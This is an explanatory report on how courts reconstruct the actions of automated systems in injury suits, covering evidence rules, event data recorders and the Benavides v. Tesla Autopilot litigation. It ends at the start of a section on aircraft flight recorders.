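# How courts have reconstructed what automated systems did in injury litigation

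## What an injured person must prove and what traces a machine leaves

An automated system is a machine or program that acts on its inputs without a person choosing each action. Examples include a car's lane-keeping software, an aircraft's autopilot and a program that trades shares. When someone sues over harm they blame on such a system, a court has to work out what happened in and around the machine, usually months or years later and often from records that nobody designed for a trial. A reconstruction is the resulting account, inferred from records, physical traces, tests and testimony.

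In a hypothetical crash, a car is travelling along a two-lane road at dusk with its automated steering on. It crosses the centre line and hits an oncoming van, whose driver breaks his hip. The car's driver swears that the wheel turned by itself. The carmaker says she pulled it. A strip of fresh tar runs diagonally across the road at that spot, and the van has only one working headlight.

There are three separate questions here.

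- **What did the system do?** Either the steering motor turned the wheel or the driver's hands did.
- **Why did it do it?** If the motor turned the wheel, the software may have taken the tar for a lane marking, or a badly soldered sensor may have sent a false reading.
- **Did that cause the harm?** Perhaps the car's driver had four seconds to steer back and was looking at her phone. Perhaps she would have seen a van with two headlights in time.

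Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A perfect record of the motor's movements answers the first but is little help with the second. Proof that the software confuses tar with paint might answer the second, but it does not show that the software did so that evening.

"Injury" here includes financial loss. A trading program that sells at a hundredth of the market price harms its owner, and the same three questions arise. A few criminal and regulatory cases also matter because they show how courts and agencies have used machine evidence, though no injured person was suing.

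### Negligence, defects and the standard of proof

In the United States, the van's driver can sue on two main grounds. One is negligence, where he must show that someone owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person or company would have, and so caused his injury. This claim is about conduct, such as whether the carmaker tested the steering software enough or whether the car's driver watched the road.

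The other route is product liability. Under its strict form, a company that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, and the claimant does not have to prove carelessness as such. Judge Porter (2026), in *Millentine Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, quotes two definitions of a defect from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. A third kind, the warning defect, covers inadequate instructions or warnings.

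In the invented crash, the bad solder would be a manufacturing defect. If the software mistakes tar for paint and a feasible version would not, that would be a design defect. A manual that never mentions the problem might be a warning defect. The solder claim depends on evidence about this one car, while the software claim can use evidence from every car that runs the same program. Because copies of a program are normally identical, complaints about software tend to be about design.

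The civil standard of proof is "more likely than not", which lawyers also call the preponderance of the evidence. The claimant bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence points equally to the motor and the driver's hands, the van's driver has not proved that the system did anything. Some rules reverse that burden or penalise a party that lost the evidence, but they are exceptions.

### Discovery and summary judgment

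The carmaker probably holds the software, the test results and perhaps the only copy of the car's data. The claimant can get them through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and data from the other. Discovery can also include physical inspection. In the Coates suit, which concerned airbags, the two sides' experts examined the car together, removed the airbag control module and downloaded its memory. But the claimant can't obtain data that the car never stored, which may include the camera image of the tar.

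Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. The judge grants it when there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the side that asked is entitled to win under the law. A fact is material if it might affect the outcome, and a dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. The judge must read the record in the other side's favour, but as Porter notes, speculation and suspicion do not create a genuine dispute.

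The sworn account of the car's driver would probably be enough to take the first question to a jury. If the van's driver had no evidence on the second, his product claim would most likely end before trial. The court would then have decided only that his evidence could not support a verdict, not that the carmaker's system worked. News reports of such rulings can easily confuse the two.

### When a malfunction can stand in for a defect

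The malfunction doctrine allows the inference that a defect was responsible when a claimant can show that a machine malfunctioned but not which part failed. Porter takes the doctrine's two conditions from the Restatement. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and in the particular case it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale. Beglinger's law-review note about surgical robots, *A Broken Theory*, divides the proof into three parts: evidence of the malfunction, evidence ruling out abnormal use, and evidence ruling out other reasonable causes.

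The doctrine would remove most of the second question for the van's driver, because he would no longer have to choose between the tar and the solder. He would still have to prove that the system turned the wheel and that the turn broke his hip. He would also have to address rival explanations, such as a careless repair or his own steering, but he would not have to rule out every one with certainty if a factory defect was the most likely cause. Similar accidents involving the same model would support his case, as would expert testimony on the possible causes. His case would be weaker if the van were old. Porter found the inference too speculative for a 14-year-old vehicle with three owners and a history of collisions and repairs.

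Courts disagree about whether the doctrine applies when the product still exists and the claimant can inspect it. The court in Porter held that it does not, predicting that the Virgin Islands' highest court would rule the same way. The airbag module had survived but held no record of the crash, and the claimant argued that this amounted to destruction of the evidence. The court answered that she could still have arranged the internal examination her own expert had proposed. It reasoned that the doctrine exists for people who have lost access to direct evidence through no fault of their own.

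That is persuasive for a cracked sensor, which an engineer can find a year later. It is less persuasive for a software error that depended on a camera's view during one half-second, because an engineer cannot recreate that view by taking the computer apart.

### Expert testimony under Rule 702

Few jurors can interpret a steering log, so both sides hire experts, and a judge decides whether the jury may hear them. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs that decision in federal courts. The witness must have the right knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the witness must then show the judge that four things are more likely than not true:

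- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The judge's role as gatekeeper comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision about an anti-nausea drug. Until then, many courts had asked mainly whether a method was generally accepted among scientists. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists the five factors that replaced this test: whether the theory or technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards and controls govern its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive. A later decision extended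 the judge's duty to all expert testimony, including engineers' testimony, and the official notes in the U.S. Code add other considerations, such as whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations.

Suppose an engineer wants to testify that the tar strip misled the software. She could drive the same model, with the same software version, over the strip fifty times at dusk and count the swerves. That would give the judge a test and an error rate. If she had only looked at photographs of the road and never considered whether the driver turned the wheel, a judge might well exclude her testimony. She only has to show that her methods are reliable, which is easier than showing that her conclusion is correct, so a judge can admit testimony from two experts who contradict each other.

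An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 wrote the existing "more likely than not" test into the rule. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as matters of weight, to be considered by the jury when deciding how much the expert's testimony was worth. JD Supra's *New Amendment Reiterates and Reinforces the Existing Standard for Admissibility* points to the same complaint in the committee's notes, particularly about courts that let the jury decide whether an expert's opinion had a sufficient basis. The National Academies trace part of the confusion to *Daubert*, which described cross-examination as the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. Some readers took this to mean that shaky evidence should be admitted.

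The amendment also changed the fourth requirement. Previously, the expert had to have applied the methods reliably; now the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of them. The aim is to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. An engineer whose test car swerved in three runs out of fifty could report that figure, but could hardly tell the jury that the tar certainly caused this crash.

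An injured person can lose the case if the court excludes their expert's testimony. In *Daubert*, after the Supreme Court sent the case back, the appeals court applied the new standard, found the families' expert testimony on causation inadmissible and upheld summary judgment against them.

### Getting a machine's record into evidence

A log is a system's time-ordered record of its inputs, internal states or actions. The party offering a log as evidence may have to overcome two objections before a jury can see it.

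The first is hearsay. Subject to many exceptions, a party may not use a person's out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent speaker. Judge Kozinski (2015), in *United States v. Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado*, explained why this rule usually does not exclude machine output. The criminal case concerned which side of the Mexican border an arrest took place on, and the evidence included a marker that Google Earth had placed on a satellite image from a set of coordinates. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion. Google Earth had worked out the marker's position without human intervention, so the marker was not a statement and could not be hearsay. Kozinski cited five other federal appeals courts that had taken the same view of machine output.

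If somebody had placed and labelled the marker by hand, it would have been hearsay. This distinction matters when records contain both machine output and human statements. A list of steering commands that the car generated is not hearsay, but a mechanic's typed remark in the service file that a sensor seemed loose is a person's statement and needs a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records.

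The second objection concerns authentication. The party offering the log must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, which here means the unaltered log from this car on this evening. One way, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. Kozinski treated worries about malfunction and tampering as questions of authentication. In practice, a witness who knows the system often authenticates the evidence. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* found only nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under this provision, and thirteen of them mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another method.

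Courts sometimes confuse authenticity with reliability. A genuine log can be wrong because the sensor that supplied its data was inaccurate. A written certificate may be enough to authenticate computer output without a live witness, but Furman notes that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. One court in the Texas Law Review survey refused to treat a UPS truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

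These rules suit a simple instrument such as a thermometer better than a system that draws conclusions. Furman's committee drafted a new Rule 707 that would apply the Rule 702 requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The rulemakers sent the draft back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a different remedy from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would widen the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI and then use the existing exceptions to sort good evidence from bad.

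A log entry can fall on either side of this debate, depending on what it is used to prove. Suppose the car's log contains the label "lane marking" at the moment of the swerve. The entry is a record of an internal state when used to prove that the software classified the tar as a lane marking, but an incorrect claim about the road when used to prove that a lane marking was there.

### What each trace can show

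The invented crash could leave seven kinds of trace. Few systems keep all of them.

| Trace | What did the system do? | Why did it do it? | Did that cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, such as speed and camera images | Partly: the car's path | Partly: what the software had to work with | Often: speeds, distances, time left to react |
| Internal states, such as operating mode, fault codes and object labels | Partly: whether automated steering was on | Yes, if someone can interpret them | Rarely |
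| Commands to the steering or brakes | Yes, as to what the system ordered | Rarely | Partly, through their timing |
| Operator inputs, such as force on the wheel | Partly: they separate the driver's acts from the system's | Partly: an override or a wrong setting | Often: whether the driver tried to intervene |
| Code | Only with the inputs to rerun it | Yes, as to what the program could do | Only through simulation |
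| Physical damage | Partly: angle and force of impact | Sometimes: a broken or badly made part | Yes: how the impact injured the person |
| People's memories | Partly: what they saw and felt | Rarely | Partly |

Investigators compare the commands sent to a machine's motors with sensor data on how the wheels actually moved, because a jammed motor may not have carried out a command. The code describes everything the program could do across millions of situations, but the injury occurred in only one of them. If the program is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input, an expert who has the saved inputs can run it again and see what it did. Without the inputs, the expert can show that an error was possible but must argue from other evidence that it happened.

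Internal states, which look like the best evidence on the second question, are useful only if someone can interpret them. In the Coates suit, the airbag module held old fault codes, some from the circuits that fire the airbags. The claimant's expert found the codes "very suspicious" but could not say what had triggered them or when, and would not testify that any of them had caused the airbags to fire.

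A blank log does not reliably show either that nothing happened or that the system malfunctioned. The same module had recorded neither the crash nor the firing of the airbags, though both had happened. The claimant took the missing record as a sign that the module was faulty. But her expert conceded that the module detected crashes and fired airbags independently of whether it recorded them, so the missing record did not show that either of those functions had failed.

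## Driver-assistance crashes and the data carmakers hold

Nearly every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder, which saves a few standard measurements, such as speed and braking, from the seconds around a crash. After the hypothetical crash on the tarred road, an expert for either side would probably download this data first. It would show the car's speed but probably not whether the driver or the car was steering, because no federal rule requires the recorder to save whether the automated steering was on.

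### The standard recorder

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, issued the governing rule, 49 CFR Part 563, in 2006. The rule sets minimum standards for event data recorders but does not require carmakers to install them. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant recorder. Carmakers must also make a download tool commercially available, so an injured person's expert can read the recorder without the carmaker's help.

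The recorder is usually built into the airbag control module. It holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory and copies them into permanent memory when the car hits something hard enough or an airbag fires. A capacitor supplies power if the crash cuts off the battery. A lighter impact may leave no record, and some commenters asked NHTSA to change the threshold so that recorders would capture crashes with pedestrians and cyclists.

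The recorder must cover speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on in the time before the crash. Four other measurements, including steering, must meet the same standard only if the recorder stores them. In the hypothetical crash, the steering wheel angle would show that the wheel turned and roughly when, but not whether a person or a motor turned it, because both can produce the same angle.

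The original rule required five seconds of data at two samples a second, or 11 readings of each measurement. In December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, or 201 readings. For a car travelling at 62 mph, the change moves the start of the record from about 140 metres before the impact to about 550 metres, and reduces the distance between readings from about 14 metres to about 3. At the old rate, a tap on the brake lasting three-tenths of a second can fall between two readings and go unrecorded.

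The timing is less precise than this spacing suggests. A reading labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself, and at that speed the car travels about 30 metres in that time. The different measurements are not synchronised either, so an expert has to be careful about saying that the driver braked before the car swerved.

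NHTSA relied on a study by Virginia Tech researchers, who found that five-second records missed the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. Using data from ordinary driving, they calculated that 20 seconds would capture what drivers did in 90 percent of cases. If intersections were excluded, 12.3 seconds would be enough. General Motors, which already recorded eight seconds, told NHTSA that eight was more than sufficient. The recorder committee of SAE International, an engineering body, objected that the extra seconds would almost always show steady driving. That is a fair point if the question is whether the brakes worked, but in a driver-assistance case the two sides may be arguing about a long steady stretch in which the driver did nothing.

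Carmakers originally had until September 1, 2027, to adopt the longer record, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) replaced that date with a phase-in. A quarter of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 1, 2028, half from 2029, three quarters from 2030 and all from September 1, 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. A car built in 2030 can therefore lawfully keep only five seconds. The industry had said it needed time to redesign memory and backup power. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the work was mostly minor software changes and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set.

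Neither rule adds a field for driver assistance. Many commenters had asked for one, and some noted that the European Union already requires it. NHTSA agreed that such data might help investigators but left the matter to future rulemaking.

American courts have admitted recorder data for more than twenty years. In *Bachman v. General Motors* (2002), a driver alleged that her airbag had deployed for no reason and made her crash. An Illinois appeals court upheld the use of the airbag module's data against her, reasoning that recording and downloading such data was not a novel technique. A Florida appeals court followed it in *Matos v. State* (2005), a criminal case in which the recorder had shown a car travelling at more than 100 mph on a residential street before a crash that killed two teenagers. Both courts asked whether the method was generally accepted, the test that *Daubert* replaced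 in federal courts. An opponent can still challenge a particular reading. Recorders commonly take speed from the wheels, and a wheel that locks or spins gives a false speed, so experts check the download against skid marks and crushed metal.

Under the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015, data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner or lessee. The act does not give the owner the much larger body of data that some carmakers receive from their cars and store on their own servers.

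### The Key Largo crash

The most detailed public account of that larger body of data comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit in federal court in Miami. It concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which combines cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system on SAE International's scale, meaning that the driver must supervise it at all times.

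The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes mostly undisputed facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S near Key Largo on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the limit but left the automated steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

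McGee told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He also told police that he braked as soon as he sat up, but according to the court's account, he did not brake before the impact. Nobody doubted that he had been careless. The suit was about what the car did while he was not looking, and whether a better system would have prevented the crash.

### How the collision snapshot went missing

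When one of its cars crashes, Tesla expects to receive a "collision snapshot", a package of data from the moments around the impact. *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, an account by the news site Electrek based on the trial transcripts, lists camera video, data from the event data recorder and traffic from the car's internal network among the contents. McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes. According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did.

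The Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, Corporal David Riso, asked a Tesla lawyer in May 2019 whether he needed a subpoena. According to Riso, as quoted by Electrek, the lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Tesla then sent call logs and the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

In June, Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen and the other ran Autopilot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it. Whether he had switched it on mattered because doing so can start a software update, which can overwrite deleted files.

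Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo followed in 2022. The court combined the suits, and in discovery the plaintiffs asked for the data, which Tesla said it did not have. In 2024 their lawyers were preparing for trial without the data when they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' adviser, a hacker who goes by greentheonly and had experience with damaged Teslas, strongly objected. The two sides eventually agreed on a forensic copy, which duplicates a memory chip bit by bit, including files the computer has marked as deleted. Thadani and Siddiqui report that greentheonly found the key data within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

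Tesla then found the file on its own servers. According to Electrek, the access logs Tesla produced show the file there at 6:16 p.m. Pacific time, two minutes after the crash, which happened in Florida at 9:14 p.m. Eastern time.

Tesla said it had searched badly for the file. According to the company's account, summarised in an April 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), its system indexes each incoming snapshot under the serial number of the Autopilot computer, then splits the package into files and indexes those under a trip number. A search therefore requires one of those two numbers. Tesla's trial lawyer, Joel Smith, told the Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy", and told the jury that it would never have hidden data that helped its case. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be an accident. A manager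 on Tesla's Autopilot team also testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The published accounts do not explain how the file was later found on Tesla's servers if that copy had been deleted.

Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to reimburse what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering it. Electrek went further and concluded that Tesla had covered up for Autopilot. Even by Tesla's account, the company wrongly told the court for years that it did not have the file, and the families learned that it did only because the police had kept the car's computer. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), advised Tesla owners to tell their insurer after a serious crash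 to put the car on hold until somebody has worked out what happened.

### What the data showed

The hacker used the recovered data to make a video of the approach, labeled with what the car's software had detected. The table combines the distances in that video with times from the court's order. The conversions between time and distance assume a steady 62 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance from impact | Event |
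|---|---|---|
| 66 seconds | about 1,800 metres | The dashboard displays a message that cruise control will not brake |
| 11 seconds | 305 metres | The intersection is in clear view for anyone watching the road, by McGee's own estimate |
| 5 seconds | 140 metres | A recorder that meets the old federal minimum begins its record |
| 1.9 seconds | 52 metres | The software detects a vehicle |
| 1.65 seconds | 46 metres | Autopilot switches itself off and displays an alert |
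| 1.3 seconds | 35 metres | The software detects a pedestrian |

A standard recorder would have captured McGee's speed and his use of the accelerator, but little else that the parties argued about. Even the new 20-second record would not have included the dashboard message.

The two sides drew different conclusions from the video. Smith said it showed how much time McGee would have had if he had been watching. It also showed the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

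Rough arithmetic supports parts of both arguments. A car braking as hard as it can on a dry road needs about 50 metres to stop from 62 mph. If the car had braked at full force as soon as the software detected the Tahoe, it might just have stopped in time, and would at least have hit the Tahoe much more slowly. A chime at the same moment would have given the driver, who was bent over the floor, less than two seconds to sit up, understand and brake. The case for a warning is therefore much stronger if the system could have given one earlier, based on its map or the stop sign. According to Electrek, Moore, the plaintiffs' engineer, testified that the map data marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer.

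The data was much less helpful on why the system behaved as it did. Autopilot switched itself off without recording a cause. The forward collision warning and the automatic emergency brake could both work at speeds up to 90 mph, but neither activated. Tesla said that McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the braking, which the plaintiffs disputed, and that the emergency brake covered only objects in the car's own lane. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged with the pedal pressed a fifth of the way down, and that McGee had not pressed it further, but they disagreed about which functions kept running. The District Court left that dispute to the jury. Moore thought that the angle of the parked Tahoe, the lighting, the speed and the lack of lane information had probably kept the brake and the warning from activating. All of these explanations are inferences from how the system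 was supposed to work.

Even simple entries needed interpreting. Schreiber told the jury that the snapshot showed McGee's hands off the wheel, while Tesla said he was holding it with one hand. The car measured the turning force on the wheel, and a hand resting lightly on it may apply too little to register. The two sides also counted the alerts differently. The court's summary mentions only one alert between the dashboard message and the crash, when Autopilot switched off. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds, a period that began nine seconds before the dashboard message.

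### The experts' disagreement

The plaintiffs relied mainly on two experts, Mary Cummings and the forensic engineer Alan Moore. They argued that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and detected obstacles without braking or warning the driver. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to exclude both experts' testimony under Rule 702.

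Moore's opinion on McGee's attentiveness relied on the car's long-term log. Autopilot warned drivers who put too little force on the wheel, and after three warnings it shut off for the rest of the drive, a shutoff Tesla called a "strikeout." McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He typically pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and had Autopilot running again after an average of two and a half minutes. On the night of the crash, he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second.

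Moore argued that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been suspended that night. Bloom found this persuasive but treated it as a matter of weight for the jury. Moore also argued that the fear of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. He cited undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was not a study but admitted the opinion based on Moore's experience as an engineer. She added that Tesla had since introduced a week-long suspension.

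The opinion about unsuitable roads had firmer support. Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, the car could identify the class of road from its location, and at least two other manufacturers already restricted their systems this way. The jury also heard Moore's reasoning about the obstacles. The Restatement's definition of a design defect requires a reasonable alternative design, but Florida law does not. Claimants there can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, so Moore did not have to name another car that would have stopped.

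Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions. Moore had said that Tesla trained its customers too little, but he didn't explain what they should have learned or how it would have helped. He had also called using "beta" software a significant risk without establishing what Tesla meant by the word. The manufacturing-defect and negligent-misrepresentation claims ended at summary judgment, which left the claims about the design and the warnings for trial.

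Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot, and Moore accepted that McGee might have crashed anyway. The log was excellent evidence of McGee's habits with Autopilot, but the experts had to infer from those habits what he would have done with a different system. After the trial, Tesla argued that this was speculation of the kind Rule 702 excludes, and cited the committee's 2023 warning against treating flaws in an expert's method as questions of weight. It also said tests showed that none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided the crash at McGee's speed.

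### Evidence from other crashes

Claimants in these cases want to tell the jury about other crashes involving the same system. Judges are wary of this because a jury may punish the company for accidents that nobody has properly examined. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida stated the test in its *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025). The party that wants to use an earlier crash must show that it was "substantially similar" and not too remote in time, and that its value as evidence outweighs any prejudice or confusion.

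The plaintiffs gave details of three crashes. A Model S driven by Joshua Brown crashed in 2016 with Autopilot on. In Kanagawa, Japan, a Model X sped up after the slower vehicle ahead of it moved aside, and its sensors did not detect a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and several pedestrians. A few months before the Key Largo crash, a Model 3 driven by a person named Banner went under a lorry's trailer at 68 mph.

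Tesla pointed out that none of those drivers had been pressing the accelerator or reaching for a dropped object, none had his hands on the wheel, and none had hit a vehicle parked sideways off the road. Bloom admitted all three crashes anyway. She reasoned that how similar a crash must be depends on what it is meant to prove, and these were meant chiefly to prove that Tesla had notice of the problem. One driver had been watching a film, another was asleep and the third was distracted for an unknown reason, which was enough to suggest Tesla knew that its monitoring did not keep drivers attentive. The difference in accelerator use might limit what the crashes could show about braking, but it had no bearing on attentiveness.

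This is sound on the question of notice but weaker as evidence of what happened on Card Sound Road, because a film and a dropped phone are different kinds of distraction, and McGee would have had the phone in any car. According to Tesla, Bloom admitted evidence during the trial of eight more accidents that the company had acknowledged in discovery, although the plaintiffs had not shown that they were similar. She also admitted evidence of others from a NHTSA report, but only to show notice. Tesla cited these rulings as one ground for seeking a new trial.

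### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and assessed Angulo's damages at $70 million. Tesla's share of those damages came to about $42 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

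It is hard to tell how much the verdict depended on Autopilot and how much on the missing snapshot. Several witnesses testified about the data. Bloom eventually ruled that Tesla's handling of it was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed the company knew its product was defective. Cummings told reporters she thought the jury had awarded the punitive damages because of the data, and Tesla quoted her remark in its motion. The verdict therefore doesn't clearly show how a jury would treat a carmaker that had handed over the same video in the first month.

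Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. On July 9, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, filed a brief supporting Tesla. A coalition of business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed one, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The appeal was still pending in August 2026. One issue is a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court that rejected punitive damages in the suit over the Banner crash. Tesla calls the record in that case materially identical.

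### Cases in which the evidence favoured the carmaker

A jury in Riverside, California, had reached the opposite result in October 2023. Four years earlier, Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were severely injured. The passengers and Lee's estate alleged that Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect by a vote of nine to three.

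The plaintiffs in Riverside showed the jury an internal Tesla analysis from 2017 that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a possible problem. Tesla said the document listed theoretical problems that it had designed the system to prevent. Such an analysis can show that a fault was conceivable, but the plaintiffs also had to prove that the system was steering at the time. In Benavides, the log showed that Autopilot was on. Where no record settles this, the claimant is at a disadvantage because they bear the burden of proof.

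After a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, the driver blamed Autopilot, but federal investigators found data showing that the accelerator had been fully pressed. This is strong evidence that the speed came from the driver, not the software. People sometimes press the wrong pedal and sincerely believe they were braking. NHTSA required ten samples a second partly to help investigators identify this mistake.

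Pedal data has limits too. A recorder stores the accelerator's signal but doesn't record the driver's foot, so a claimant can argue that faulty electronics produced the signal, as claimants did about Toyota's throttle software. Evidence that the driver pressed the pedal also doesn't always clear the carmaker. McGee was pressing the accelerator, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible because the plaintiffs complained that the system stayed on while he did so.

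### What settlements keep from view

Most of what the public knows about Tesla's crash data comes from a trial that a settlement could have prevented. Tesla settled at least four earlier suits before trial, by Thadani and Siddiqui's count. Angulo and the sister of Benavides Leon told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a lot of money when Tesla offered a confidential settlement in this case too.

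Genesis Giovanni Mendoza-Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S struck a fire engine parked across a California highway. *Mendoza v. Tesla* settled in September 2026, so no jury decided whether the driver-assistance system was on, why it failed to stop the car or whether that caused the death. After a settlement, the logs and expert reports exchanged in discovery usually stay with the parties, often under a court order that restricts their use. Later claimants may then have to repeat the search without knowing what files exist or what the company calls them. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones.

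Greentheonly told the Washington Post that Tesla has since tightened access to its computers, and that he would not be able to extract the data from a similar crash today.

### Recorders that show who was driving

Other countries have begun to require the missing field by law. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 but does not apply in the United States, covers systems that drive a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision (SAE International's Level 3). A car with such a system must carry a "data storage system for automated driving" in addition to its event data recorder. The storage system records each time the driving system switches on or off or prompts the driver to take over, as well as each emergency manoeuvre, detected collision and serious failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second. For some events, such as switching off, it also gives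 a reason, for instance that the driver pressed the off button or grabbed the wheel. The storage system must have room for 2,500 entries, intended to represent about six months of use.

Such a list would be a poor way to reconstruct a crash, because it has no video and records time only to the second, and a car at 62 mph travels 28 metres in a second. But it shows whether the person or the system was driving, and would have done so in Riverside if the list had survived the fire.

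Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required cars with highly or fully automated driving to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The car's registered keeper must have the data passed to other people who need it to bring or defend a claim over an accident involving the car. The data must be kept for six months, or for three years if the car has been in an accident. Under a 2021 amendment, keepers of vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel must store considerably more, including speed, acceleration, weather conditions, software version and commands sent from outside. They must store this data after near misses as well as accidents.

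In the United States, the supplier Bosch recommended similar recorders to NHTSA in response to the 2022 proposal. In 2025 a group from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers urged NHTSA to adopt its own standard, calling the device a "scientific witness" that distinguishes human from machine operation.

The UN and German rules apply to systems that take over the driving for a time, so legal responsibility may depend on who had control at a given second. They would not have covered McGee's car, which had a Level 2 system. With such a system the driver is responsible throughout, and both sides in Benavides accepted that McGee was. They disputed which functions were still running while he pressed the accelerator and why none of them braked, and a log entry reading "system on" would not have resolved that.

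## Air crashes, flight recorders and official investigations

An airliner carries two recorders, which together store much of what an American carmaker may leave out of an event data recorder, including whether the autopilot was on. A government agency reads them before injured people and their experts do, and in the United States a statute limits what a jury may hear of the agency's work.

### What the recorders store

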